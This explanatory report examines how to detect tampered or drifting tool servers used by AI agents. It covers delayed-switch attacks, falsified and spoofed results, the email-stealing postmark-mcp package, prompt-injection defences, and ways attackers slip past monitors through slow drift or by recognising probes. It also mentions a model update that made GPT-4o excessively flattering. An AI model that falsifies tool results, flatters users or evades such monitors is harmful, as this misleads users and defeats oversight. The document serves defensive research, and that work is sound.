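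Some software stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a tool's approved definition, and raises an alarm if the definition changes. This check is useful against flaws like MCPoison, a 2025 case cited by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, in which programming tools continued to trust an approved configuration after someone had altered the program behind it. But a hash of the definition can't reveal a change in the tool's answers. When Chen and colleagues used one to pick the original tool from five with identical definitions, it was right 20 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

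Pinning a tool to one version has limits too. The email tool postmark-mcp had fifteen clean releases before an update began to leak messages. Chen and colleagues replayed tools for eleven weeks, and some changed their answers even though their versions stayed the same. A customer of a remote server may have no version to pin. Public tool registries do not solve this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, Gautam Bharti tracked changes in registry descriptions for 89 days, but he could not tell from his data how the tools behaved.

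The department therefore has to examine the answers themselves. It can compare live answers with earlier ones, send test queries whose correct answers it has stored, or ask a language model to judge whether the tool's behaviour has drifted.

### Servers that return correct results at first

TrustShiftProbe, the benchmark by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, uses servers that switch after a set number of calls. If rₜ is the correct result of call t, the server returns

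rₜ if t < N, and A(rₜ) if t ≥ N

where A is an alteration and N is the call at which it starts. The switch depends only on the number of calls, so there is no trigger phrase to search for.

The benchmark has nine attacks in three families:

- **Structural violation** removes or empties part of a result. The server might return an empty list, or omit a note that certain data are confidential.
- **Semantic corruption** keeps the format and falsifies the content. "Pass" becomes "fail", a figure drifts a little further with each call, or the server returns genuine data about the wrong company.
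- **Scope expansion** tries to make the agent reveal secrets, such as access keys, or misuse its other tools.

For the summariser, the equivalents would be a summary that omits the termination clause, an accurate summary of someone else's contract, and an instruction to send the contract to an outside address.

The researchers had GPT-4o generate ten tasks for each attack in each of four domains: financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. Six models attempted the 360 tasks, with up to 15 tool calls per session. The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent received an altered result. An attack succeeded if the agent adopted the attacker's version in its final answer, and failed if it answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

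Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 69.5 per cent of these sessions on average, ranging from 60.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 74.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. Rostamzadeh and colleagues report no runs in which the server falsified results from the first call, so they are wrong to call these rates direct evidence that the correct early results make the agent less suspicious. An agent with no other source for a share price would probably accept a false one at any point. Returning correct results at first certainly helps the attacker get past tests before deployment, but its effect on the agent remains unmeasured.

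### How SHIELD uses the honest period

The same researchers built a monitor, SHIELD, that learns what is normal from the early calls of each session. It has three tiers.

The first tier scans each result for obvious damage, such as an empty result where earlier ones had content, a missing value in a field that was always filled, or an answer that does not mention the requested item. It also checks for field names that are on a list of suspicious names. The scan takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

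The second tier compares the result statistically with earlier ones. It checks for added or missing fields, an unusual number of records, irregular timing and extreme numbers. A number is extreme if it lies too far outside the middle half of the earlier values, measured in multiples of that half's width (the interquartile range). Suppose the summariser has reported notice periods of 30, 30, 60, 90 and 90 days. The middle half runs from 30 to 90, so the interquartile range is 60. If the monitor allows 1.5 ranges on either side, a common choice, it accepts anything from −60 to 180 days, so a falsified period of 6 days would pass. The check suits tools whose correct answers lie close together, but notice periods legitimately vary between contracts.

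In the third tier, a language model compares the result with an example from the honest period, the user's goal and the item requested, then labels it "clean", "suspicious" or "compromised". This tier is meant to catch false content that looks normal, so it is the most relevant to a text tool. However, the main results use only alarms from the first two tiers, and the paper does not report separately what the third adds.

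If an alarm is serious enough, SHIELD blocks the result and gives the agent an error message instead.

An attacker who behaves well to pass the approval tests also supplies a clean baseline, which SHIELD exploits. One who attacks at once may contaminate the baseline. But even a clean baseline is small, because in a session of 15 calls, at most 14 can precede an altered one. Under the conformal rule described earlier, a threshold set from 14 results could not guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/15, or 6.7 per cent. Rostamzadeh and colleagues instead calibrated SHIELD's thresholds on separate tasks.

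### What SHIELD stops and what remains

SHIELD reduced the mean attack success rate from 69.5 to 42.7 per cent. The paper gives results for each attack and model but no averages by family. Giving every attack and model equal weight produces these:

| Family | Number of attacks | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural violation | 4 | 84% | 54% |
| Semantic corruption | 3 | 85% | 51% |
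| Scope expansion | 2 | 16% | 9% |

The same weighting gives overall rates of 69.5 and 42.9 per cent, which nearly match the published rates. Scope expansion rarely worked even without SHIELD. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to resist instructions in tool outputs but not to doubt the data in those outputs.

Two attacks account for much of the remaining attack success rate. In the first, the server stops returning data, which succeeded about 99 per cent of the time with or without SHIELD. The monitor can detect an empty result but can't supply the missing data, so the task still fails. Excluding this attack, the average falls from 66 to 36 per cent, which better measures how well SHIELD protects agents from false information.

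The second is entity spoofing, in which the server returns genuine data about the wrong item. Its success rate fell only from 90.6 to 74.0 per cent. The researchers explain that such data are consistent and correctly formatted, so a monitor without access to the truth cannot detect the attack. The output of some tools can still be checked, however. The purchasing department has the contract it sent, so it can check whether the summary names the right parties.

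SHIELD also did little for code repositories, where it reduced attack success from 70.0 to 64.7 per cent, compared with 70.6 to 26.8 per cent for web browsing. Repository results are long and have many fields, which makes the baseline noisier and small alterations harder to detect.

The average false alarm rate was 7.7 per cent of calls, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. Each false alarm blocks a correct result, so if errors were independent, a session with ten correct results would have a 55 per cent chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.923¹⁰). The rate ranged from 1.0 per cent in the tasks used to test one attack to 15.5 per cent in those used to test another. This variation probably comes from the tasks, because the servers return correct results before the switch whichever attack follows.

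The paper reports accuracy for each attack but not recall. For "dependency hijack", in which a simulated failure in the server's supplier cuts the result short, accuracy was 24.5 per cent and the false alarm rate was 1.9 per cent. SHIELD therefore passed 98.1 per cent of correct results. Accuracy is a weighted average of that figure and recall, so recall was at most 24.5 per cent.

The researchers did not test attackers who adjust their speed to SHIELD's baseline. One of the nine attacks changes values gradually, and SHIELD cut its success rate from 77.1 to 40.5 per cent. But the whole change had to fit into a 15-call session, and an attacker working over months could take much smaller steps.

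### Comparing answers to secret probes

ProbeID, the system by Chen and colleagues, checks a tool for changes without waiting for a suspicious live result. When the department approves a tool, ProbeID generates test inputs that fit the tool's schema and stores the tool's answers. Later it secretly picks some of these inputs, sends them again and measures how far the new answers are from the stored ones.

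The distance runs from 0 to 1. Two single values, such as numbers or strings, have distance 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. For a reply with several fields, ProbeID averages the fields' distances, counting a missing field as 1. For example, if a reply contains a contract's length, start date and notice period, and only the notice period is wrong, the distance is 1/3. ProbeID compares lists the same way, item by item. It also compares whether the call succeeded and any recorded effect on stored data, and a difference in either raises the distance.

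The system was designed for an agent that has to find the approved tool among impostors with copied descriptions. It selects the candidate with the smallest average distance from the stored answers, but abstains if that distance is too large or if the two nearest candidates are too close together to tell apart.

In a test with eight impostors, ProbeID chose the right tool in 95.6 per cent of cases when it had to choose. Three methods that selected by description were right 11.1 per cent of the time, or one in nine. All of ProbeID's misses were ties in which at least one impostor gave the same answers as the original to every available probe.

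### How many probes are enough

Let g be the separation, the smallest gap between the average distance of a wrong tool and that of the right one. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far an average over m independent probes can stray from its true value. For one candidate, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For N candidates, the probability that any of them has such an error is at most N times as large. If every error is below g/2, the right tool must be the nearest. Setting ε = g/2 and limiting the total error probability to d gives

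m > (2 / g²) ln(2N / d)

With nine candidates, an error probability of 0.05 and a separation of 0.5, this requires 48 probes. With a separation of 0.1, it requires 1,178. The number of candidates matters much less, since 90 candidates at a separation of 0.5 need only 66 probes. But each candidate has to answer every probe, so 48 probes for nine candidates require 432 calls.

These numbers apply when ProbeID must name a tool. If it can abstain, it needs four times as many probes to guarantee that it will usually name the right tool as well as avoid naming a wrong one. For the first example, that is 189 probes.

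The purchasing department has a simpler problem, because only one summariser answers under the approved name. In this case ProbeID accepts the tool if the average distance is at most

s + √(ln(2/d) / 2m)

where s is the distance between two sets of answers from the unchanged tool. It reliably refuses a replacement whose separation is more than twice the square root. This gives the earlier formula with N = 1, or 30 probes for a separation of 0.5 and 738 for 0.1. With few probes, the test is useless. For a single probe the square root is 1.36, more than the largest possible distance, so ProbeID would accept anything.

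No number of probes helps if none of them reaches the changed behaviour, for example because it depends on a rare trigger.

The probes must also be secret, because an attacker who knows which ones to expect can make the tool answer them all correctly. If an attacker copies the original tool's answers for 90 per cent of inputs and falsifies the rest, sixteen secret probes have an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of drawing at least one falsified answer. The probes must also look like ordinary requests, though the malicious servers in these experiments did not try to tell the two apart. A run of 48 probes would also trigger the change in a server that switches after ten calls, but not in one that counts days or real users instead.

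### Exact comparison, MMD and embeddings

ProbeID's distance is not always the best one. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on the same cases, each with the original tool and four impostors. The table shows how often each method chose the original:

| Comparison | Fixed outputs | Ten extra fields that change on every call | Each value altered with 20% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeID's distance | 95.2% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
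| Exact comparison | 95.2% | 8.3% | 64.1% |
| MMD | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Distance between embeddings | 95.2% | 86.8% | 91.7% |
| Type and length of the reply only | 92.7% | 85.1% | 90.5% |

When outputs are fixed, exact comparison works as well as ProbeID's distance. It fails when every reply contains something new, because no two replies are then identical. MMD, computed here on short character sequences rather than embeddings, tolerates heavy noise best. With eight impostors at the highest noise level, it scored 94.4 per cent and ProbeID scored 88.1. But MMD compares whole sets of answers, so the formula for the number of probes does not apply to it.

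The last row suggests that the benchmark is easy. A method that reads none of the content finds the original more than nine times in ten, so most of the altered replies must have differed in length. An attacker who changes "60" to "90" would leave the length unchanged.

For a tool with fixed outputs, exact comparison can also need far fewer probes. If a reply contains 480 values and the replacement always falsifies one of them, ProbeID's distance is 1/480, and the single-tool formula requires about 1.7 million probes. Exact comparison counts every such reply as completely different, so the separation is 1 and eight probes are enough.

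Chen and colleagues also asked a language model with 32 billion parameters to pick the tool whose answers matched the stored ones. With eight impostors, the model was right 95.0 per cent of the time, and ProbeID was right 95.2 per cent of the time on the same cases. The model took 3.4 seconds per decision on a large graphics processor, while ProbeID took 3.5 milliseconds on one CPU core. These times exclude how long the tools take to answer the probes.

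### Probes in a working agent

To test ProbeID in use, Chen and colleagues ran an agent on 16 tasks that involved four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. In half the runs, an altered server replaced the original under the same name. The researchers then repeated the agent's calls on the original server. If the results differed, the agent had received a wrong value, and a task with at least one wrong value counted as tainted.

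With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 checked calls returned wrong values, compared with 93 of 1,476 without it. ProbeID refused another 102 calls. The number of tainted tasks fell from 15 of 16 to nine. Six tasks improved and none got worse, and a split this one-sided would occur about 3 per cent of the time if improvement and deterioration were equally likely. The reduction in tainted tasks is probably real, but with 16 tasks its size is uncertain (95 per cent interval 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points).

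All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One tool computes the determinant of a stored matrix. The automatic probes referred to matrices that nobody had created, so the original and altered versions both returned a message that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts units in batches, and the generator could produce only seven different probes for it. A person who knew the tools could have fixed both problems, for instance by creating a matrix before probing the first tool.

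ProbeID refused no calls when the original servers were running, but it made about 126,000 probe calls in the run with altered servers. Exact comparison with at most 32 probes per check made about 8,400 probe calls and left 22 wrong values and eight tainted tasks. Chen and colleagues chose this version after seeing earlier results, so it needs a test on new tools.

The benchmark's own success measure was 100 per cent with or without wrong values, so a developer who monitored only task completion would not have noticed them.

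### A language model that grades drift

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence with three stages. Before real use, the first stage sends invented requests to the server and asks a language model whether the answers fit the tool's description. The second runs the tool in a restricted environment and monitors its access to files and the network. The third looks for drift over repeated calls.

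The drift stage uses the first five calls as a baseline. After every three further calls, a language model compares recent behaviour with that baseline and grades the drift from 1 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for rejecting the server. Under its instructions, change alone is not malicious, and the model should give a high grade only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. The model must also give a reason and choose from 11 listed signals, such as a shift in output, an instruction in the output or a connection to a new website.

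This grade depends on more than a difference in meaning. More cautious summaries from a new model should get a low grade, and a summary containing a request for an access key should get a high one. But a summary with a falsified notice period may also get a low grade, because it still looks like a summary and has no side effects.

The headline result is that the complete system stopped 95.3 per cent of attacks, compared with 10.1 per cent for agents without it. Most of this has nothing to do with drift detection. Zhou and colleagues tested six collections of attacks and switched on the drift stage for only one, which contains 16 servers that turn malicious after several calls. Averaged over the six models, the stages stopped the following shares of these attacks:

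| Stage | Share of delayed attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Invented requests before use | 25% |
| Restricted environment | 47% |
| Drift grading | 18% |
| None | 10% |

The drift stage thus caught about three of the 16 servers and contributed about 3 of the 95.3 percentage points in the overall result. It could act only on servers that had passed the first two stages, and it caught 64 per cent of those. This share varied widely between models, with GPT-4o-mini catching about one in seven and Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 catching more than three quarters.

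The 25 per cent in the first row is odd, since these servers were supposed to behave normally at that point. False alarms may explain part of it. With Qwen3, the first stage rejected 24 per cent of the delayed attackers, but MCPShield also wrongly flagged 29 per cent of harmless servers. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 55 and 2 per cent, so false alarms can't explain all of it. The average false alarm rate over the six models was 11.6 per cent. Most of the individual rates are multiples of 1/17, which suggests there were only 17 harmless servers. The paper gives no separate false alarm rate for the drift stage.

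MCPShield also labels its invented requests as tests. A malicious server could read that label and answer correctly, which would defeat the first stage.

### What carries over to model-written text

The experiments on all three systems mainly used tools that return structured data, such as share prices, unit conversions and weather reports. None of the tools the papers describe in detail uses a language model to write its answers, so the detection rates do not transfer to the summariser.

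ProbeID's distance would fail to distinguish a summariser that rewords every answer from a malicious replacement. It treats a text field as a single value, so "on 60 days' notice" and "with 60 days' notice" count as completely different. The summariser's distance from its own stored answers is therefore close to 1, and a malicious replacement can't be much further away. Exact comparison has the same problem.

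The formula for the number of probes is more useful, because it works for any score between 0 and 1 on independent probes. The department could write test contracts with known notice periods and score each summary 0 if it reports the period correctly and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the normal summariser gets the period wrong 2 per cent of the time and an altered one 52 per cent. The separation is then 0.5, so 30 test contracts are enough.

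A drift score based on embeddings gives a much smaller separation if only one fact changes. Suppose that normal summaries lie 0.04 from the stored ones on average and falsified summaries 0.05. The formula then asks for nearly 74,000 probes. That is a worst-case figure, and Chen and colleagues give a better bound for scores that vary little:

m > (8σ² / g² + 4 / 3g) ln(2N / d)

where σ is the standard deviation of the score. If σ is 0.02, about 610 probes are enough. That is still 20 times as many as the direct check of the notice period needs.

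SHIELD's simplest checks apply here with small changes. An empty summary, a missing section or a summary that names none of the parties is suspicious however the summary is worded. SHIELD's numerical baseline does not apply, for the reason given earlier, and its language-model tier would need to be tested separately.

MCPShield's drift grader can process free text, but in the experiments it received at most 800 characters of each output. A falsified clause near the end of a long summary would not reach it. The grader compares the tool's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and its description, so it would also need the contract to detect a wrong notice period.

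## Missed harm and false alarms

A drift detector misses harm that leaves the tool's text looking normal, and it raises false alarms when the text changes for an innocent reason. Better embeddings and thresholds solve only part of the problem, because in many of these cases the text does not contain the information needed to tell an attack from normal behaviour.

### Harm that never enters the text

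In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package that AI agents use to send email, was stealing its users' messages. The publisher had copied a legitimate project and added one line of code that blind-copied (BCC) him on every email, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. The package had 1,500 downloads a week. Postmark, the email service whose name the package used, says that it was not involved and that the attacker built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor in version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives the same version.

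If an email tool also sends a copy of a message to a thief, its usual reply that it has sent the message is still true, so a drift score computed from that reply would not detect the theft. Comparing the replies to stored probes would not help either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can leak an entire message history and still pass ProbeID, as long as it returns the right answers.

The fifteen clean versions may also have spanned only about two days. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The number of clean releases is therefore a poor measure of how long a tool has been trustworthy.

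The summariser's provider could do the same kind of harm by passing every contract to a competitor while still returning perfect summaries. The purchasing department can limit the damage by removing names and prices before sending a contract. It can also put a unique email address in a test contract. A message to that address would show that someone had read and used the contract, but receiving no messages would not show that the contract was safe.

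### A single wrong value

Other attacks do change the text, but only by one value. In the attack that Rostamzadeh and colleagues call semantic reversal, a server changes "in stock" to "out of stock", or reverses a list so that the agent takes the wrong entry as the top match. Both stock values are valid, so they pass a format check, and such edits often barely change the embedding.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a structural monitor on a closely related problem, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London, or another patient's identifier. Although the corruption was in the request and not in the tool's output, the agent received genuine data about the wrong item, as it might from a dishonest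 tool.

These substitutions raised the error rate from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent over 1,085 pairs of runs. In the 376 pairs where the corrupted run's calls all executed cleanly, the rate rose from 26.3 to 71.0 per cent. The agents rarely repeated the call with the right value.

The monitor stopped an agent at its second formatting or execution error. It stopped 3.2 per cent of 374 runs with a wrong value (about 12) and 3.5 per cent of runs of the same tasks without one (about 13), so the alarms had no visible connection with the wrong values. If we treat the two groups as independent, the figures are compatible with the monitor detecting the wrong value in at most 2 or 3 per cent of the runs that had one.

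### How many outputs a test needs

A developer might hope to detect small changes by collecting more outputs. Suppose that normal outputs follow a distribution P and the outputs of a harmful tool follow Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how easily a test can tell them apart:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, suppose 50 per cent of normal summaries recommend legal advice, 57 per cent of an altered tool's summaries do, and the summaries are otherwise alike. The divergence is then about 0.01 nats per output.

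According to Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, the miss rate of the best possible test on n independent outputs falls roughly as e^(−nD) when the false alarm rate is fixed. For a miss rate of 5 per cent, this gives

n ≈ ln(1 / 0.05) / D = 3.0 / 0.01 = 300

The lemma describes how fast the miss rate falls in large samples, so 300 is only a rough guide. If a score follows a bell curve and only its average changes, a divergence of 0.01 nats corresponds to a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. With 300 outputs and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, even the best test would miss that shift 21 per cent of the time. It would need about 540 outputs to reduce the miss rate to 5 per cent, or about 1,120 if the false alarm rate also had to be 0.1 per cent. Halving the shift quadruples the number of outputs needed. A real detector usually needs more, because Q is unknown and an embedding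 discards some of the information in the text.

A calculated threshold can also be too loose to detect a change that affects few inputs. Chen and colleagues tested replacement tools that returned falsified answers for one input in twenty. ProbeID accepted the replacement for 14 of 22 local tools, even when it used every stored probe.

In some cases, a shift can't be detected from the outputs alone, however many there are. Suppose half of a shop's items are in stock and a tampered tool reverses every answer. Half of the answers are still "in stock", so the divergence between the distributions of normal and reversed answers is 0. Detecting the reversal requires matching each answer to its item and checking whether the shop has that item.

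Comparing outputs with known facts can therefore improve detection more than collecting more outputs. In the earlier example, the normal summariser reports the wrong notice period in 2 per cent of summaries and an altered one in 52 per cent. If each summary is labelled right or wrong, the divergence between the two summarisers is 0.63 nats per output, 63 times the earlier figure. Eight test contracts are enough, because an alarm that sounds when at least two of the eight summaries are wrong has a false alarm rate of 1.0 per cent and a miss rate of 2.7 per cent.

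Gradual change also delays detection. Suppose that the average drift score rises by 0.001 standard deviations with each output. A test given the direction and speed of the change in advance would need about 320 outputs to reach error rates of 5 per cent. By then the average would have moved by 0.32 standard deviations, and the agent would already have used all of those outputs. An attacker who knows how the detector works can keep each change small enough to stay below its threshold.

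### Tools that change without an attack

The eleven-week study by Chen and colleagues gives the best evidence on innocent change in real tools. Seven of the 59 tools drifted, although their versions were fixed. The researchers replayed the recorded requests eleven times, and the table shows how far each of the seven moved on ProbeID's distance scale, where 1 means completely different answers:

| Tool | Cause | Distance from the first answers |
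|---|---|---|
| Current weather | New weather | 1.00 from the first day |
| Weather forecast | New weather | 0.48 to 0.71 |
| Air quality | New readings | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Documentation recommender | Probably the online service behind it | 0.10 after one day, rising to 1.00 by day 55 |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | New wording of error messages after a reinstallation | 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80 from day 22 |

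The reinstalled servers in the last row kept their version numbers, but their software kit accepts a wide range of versions of the library that writes the error messages. The researchers had not recorded which version of the library the servers used before, so they could only infer its role. They could not identify what changed in the documentation service. The answers from two other tools on the same server did not change.

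How a change develops over time gives a clue to its cause. The reinstallation caused a single jump, after which the answers stayed the same, while the documentation recommender kept drifting further from its first answers. But an attacker who replaces a tool's code would also cause a jump, so a jump does not indicate an innocent cause.

In the last two rounds, the outputs of ten tools had shifted, but the researchers traced three of the shifts to their own equipment, leaving seven. Two of the three tools had never worked in the test because their connection was already closed, and the text of the resulting error had changed. The third listed an extra folder after someone renamed a directory on the test machine. Normal variation can also look like a shift. On the first day, 12 tools gave at least one answer that differed from the record, but only four had changed beyond their usual variation.

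The probes also could not detect changes in the useful output of 18 of the 59 tools, because those tools answered every probe with an error when the researchers recorded the baseline. Chen and colleagues later applied one of ProbeID's thresholds to the final round and rejected four tools. Three had really changed and one had timed out, so a security team investigating the four alarms would not have found an attack.

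Language model providers have described similar changes in their own products. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because it had made the model excessively flattering. Anthropic said that three faults in its serving systems had worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt for Grok's account on X without authorisation. After the change to these standing instructions, which the model receives before a user's message, Grok raised a political topic in unrelated replies.

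Changes like these in the summariser's model could also set off a drift alarm. When Chen and colleagues tested a stricter threshold for ProbeID, it rejected every legitimate update that changed a tool's answers.

### Investigating an alarm

The developer should first save the flagged output, its input and all available version numbers, because the provider may change the tool again. If the output contains an instruction to the agent or a request for a password, the department should suspend the tool before investigating further. The remaining steps take little enough effort to carry out for most alarms.

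1. Repeat the input. Suppose that a summary left out the termination clause. The developer sends the same contract 20 times over several days. If all 20 summaries leave the clause out, the random draw of tokens is not the cause. If none does, the contract probably contains no reliable trigger, since one that worked even 14 per cent of the time would have had a 95 per cent chance of firing at least once. A trigger that depends on a past date or on the number of calls remains possible. A single repetition proves little. In Gurram's study, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 received different marks on about 15 per cent of tasks.

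2. Replay the stored probes. If the answers have shifted, a change in users' requests can't be the whole explanation, because the probes are the same as before. If the answers have not shifted, a general change in the tool is unlikely, but a trigger that the probes lack is still possible. Tools that remember earlier calls need a fresh session. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that adds to a running total. In a shared session, all its answers differed from the stored ones although the tool had not changed, and in a fresh session they all matched.

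3. Compare versions of the tool, its libraries, its model and prompt, and the monitor's own software. If the old version of the tool still runs, the developer sends both versions the same inputs on the same day. A consistent difference points to the update and rules out a change in an outside service that both versions use. If both give the new kind of answer, the update is not the cause. Identical version numbers rule out very little, as the eleven-week study demonstrates.

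4. Check whether the requests changed. The developer recalculates the baseline average using the new mix of request types. In the earlier example of the switch to leases, the recalculated average matches the new outputs exactly, so the alarm is no evidence that the tool changed. If a difference remains within one type of request, the mix of types does not explain it.

5. Test the suspected condition. The developer replaces the suspicious phrase in the contract with a neutral one of similar length, then sends each version ten times in random order. If all ten summaries of the original omit the clause and none of the others does, the probability of such a split by chance is 1 in 184,756. That rules out coincidence and any change that affects both versions equally. It doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor, because an odd phrase may simply confuse the model. A developer who tried many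 phrases should confirm the result on other contracts. If the two versions give similar summaries, only that one phrase is cleared.

6. Inspect side effects. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) tells users of the package to search their email logs for blind copies to the attacker's domain and to replace any credentials they sent through it. For other tools, the developer checks network connections, changed files and the use of access keys. A complete log with nothing suspicious in it rules out harm through the channel it covers, as long as the tool could not alter the log. The summariser runs on its provider's machines, so the department's own logs can't rule out a leak from there.

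7. Have a person read the outputs beside the source documents. A reader with the contract can rule out a harmless rewording and can recognise a wrong notice period, but the text alone will rarely reveal whether an attack, an update or an ordinary mistake produced it.

The source documents matter in the last step because careful readers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Gurram asked three people to mark 100 runs, and they agreed unanimously on 91. But they saw only descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", not the correct values. An automatic check against the correct values disagreed with the majority in 18 cases. The correct values supported the check in 16 of them, and the other two were ambiguous.

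Language models had the same difficulty. A panel of three, also working from the task descriptions, estimated that the wrong arguments increased errors by 2.5 percentage points, but the increase was 22.0 points when measured against the correct values.

### Checks on values, formats and permissions

A value check compares specific facts in the output with a source that the tool doesn't control, such as the contract. Requests can be checked the same way. In Gurram's data, comparing each call's arguments with the user's question separated corrupted runs from normal ones, though partly because of how the experiment created the corruption.

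A crude value check can do more harm than good. One rule in Gurram's monitor stopped the agent if its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The rule stopped GPT-4o-mini 62 times. By a rough measure of correctness, only 24 per cent of those answers would have been wrong, compared with 56 per cent of all answers. The rule had flagged list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported facts. A check for the summariser should therefore establish that a value is a notice period before comparing it with anything.

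Format checks are good at removing instructions from fields that should contain data. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method in which a language model specifies the expected data, their format and their limits before each tool call. For example, a date might have to follow a fixed pattern, and an age might have to lie between 0 and 120. After the call, the model extracts only the data that fit and discards the rest.

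This works less well for a long text, such as an email or a summary, where an instruction can hide among legitimate sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second check, in which they show the text to a model and see whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the system rejects the text or removes the part responsible. With both checks, attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average. But these attacks were all injected instructions. A summary that says "6 days" instead of "60 days" would pass both checks, because it has the right format and gives the model no reason to call a tool.

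Permission checks test whether a tool refuses the requests it should. Chen and colleagues built a tool that returns a protected document only to callers with a valid access token, and a replacement that returns it to anyone. The two give identical answers to users with valid tokens, so monitoring ordinary traffic would not reveal the switch. ProbeID detected the replacement because half of its probes used invalid tokens. It would not have detected a replacement that rejected every invalid token except one known only to the attacker.

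For tools that store data, the developer also has to check that an action happened. In another of their experiments, a replacement database silently ignored any attempt to change an existing entry. ProbeID detected this by reading the entry again after the update.

Restrictions can prevent some harm without detecting it. If the email service had accepted only recipients the user had approved, it could have blocked the copies that postmark-mcp sent. The rule has to run outside the package, because an attacker who controls the package's code can remove any rule inside it.

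TraceAegis, a system by Liu and colleagues, learns from logs of an agent's tool calls which calls normally follow which. It then flags sequences that break the usual order or don't make sense together. In a clinic, for example, it should flag an agent's decision to send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The researchers tested it on healthcare and corporate procurement, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sequences for each, and it reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. Abnormal sequences are far rarer in real use, so its precision there would probably be lower.

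This kind of check might catch an agent that reads a tampered summary and then emails the contract to a stranger, because the email is a separate tool call. It would not have caught postmark-mcp, which added the extra recipient inside a call the user had asked for.
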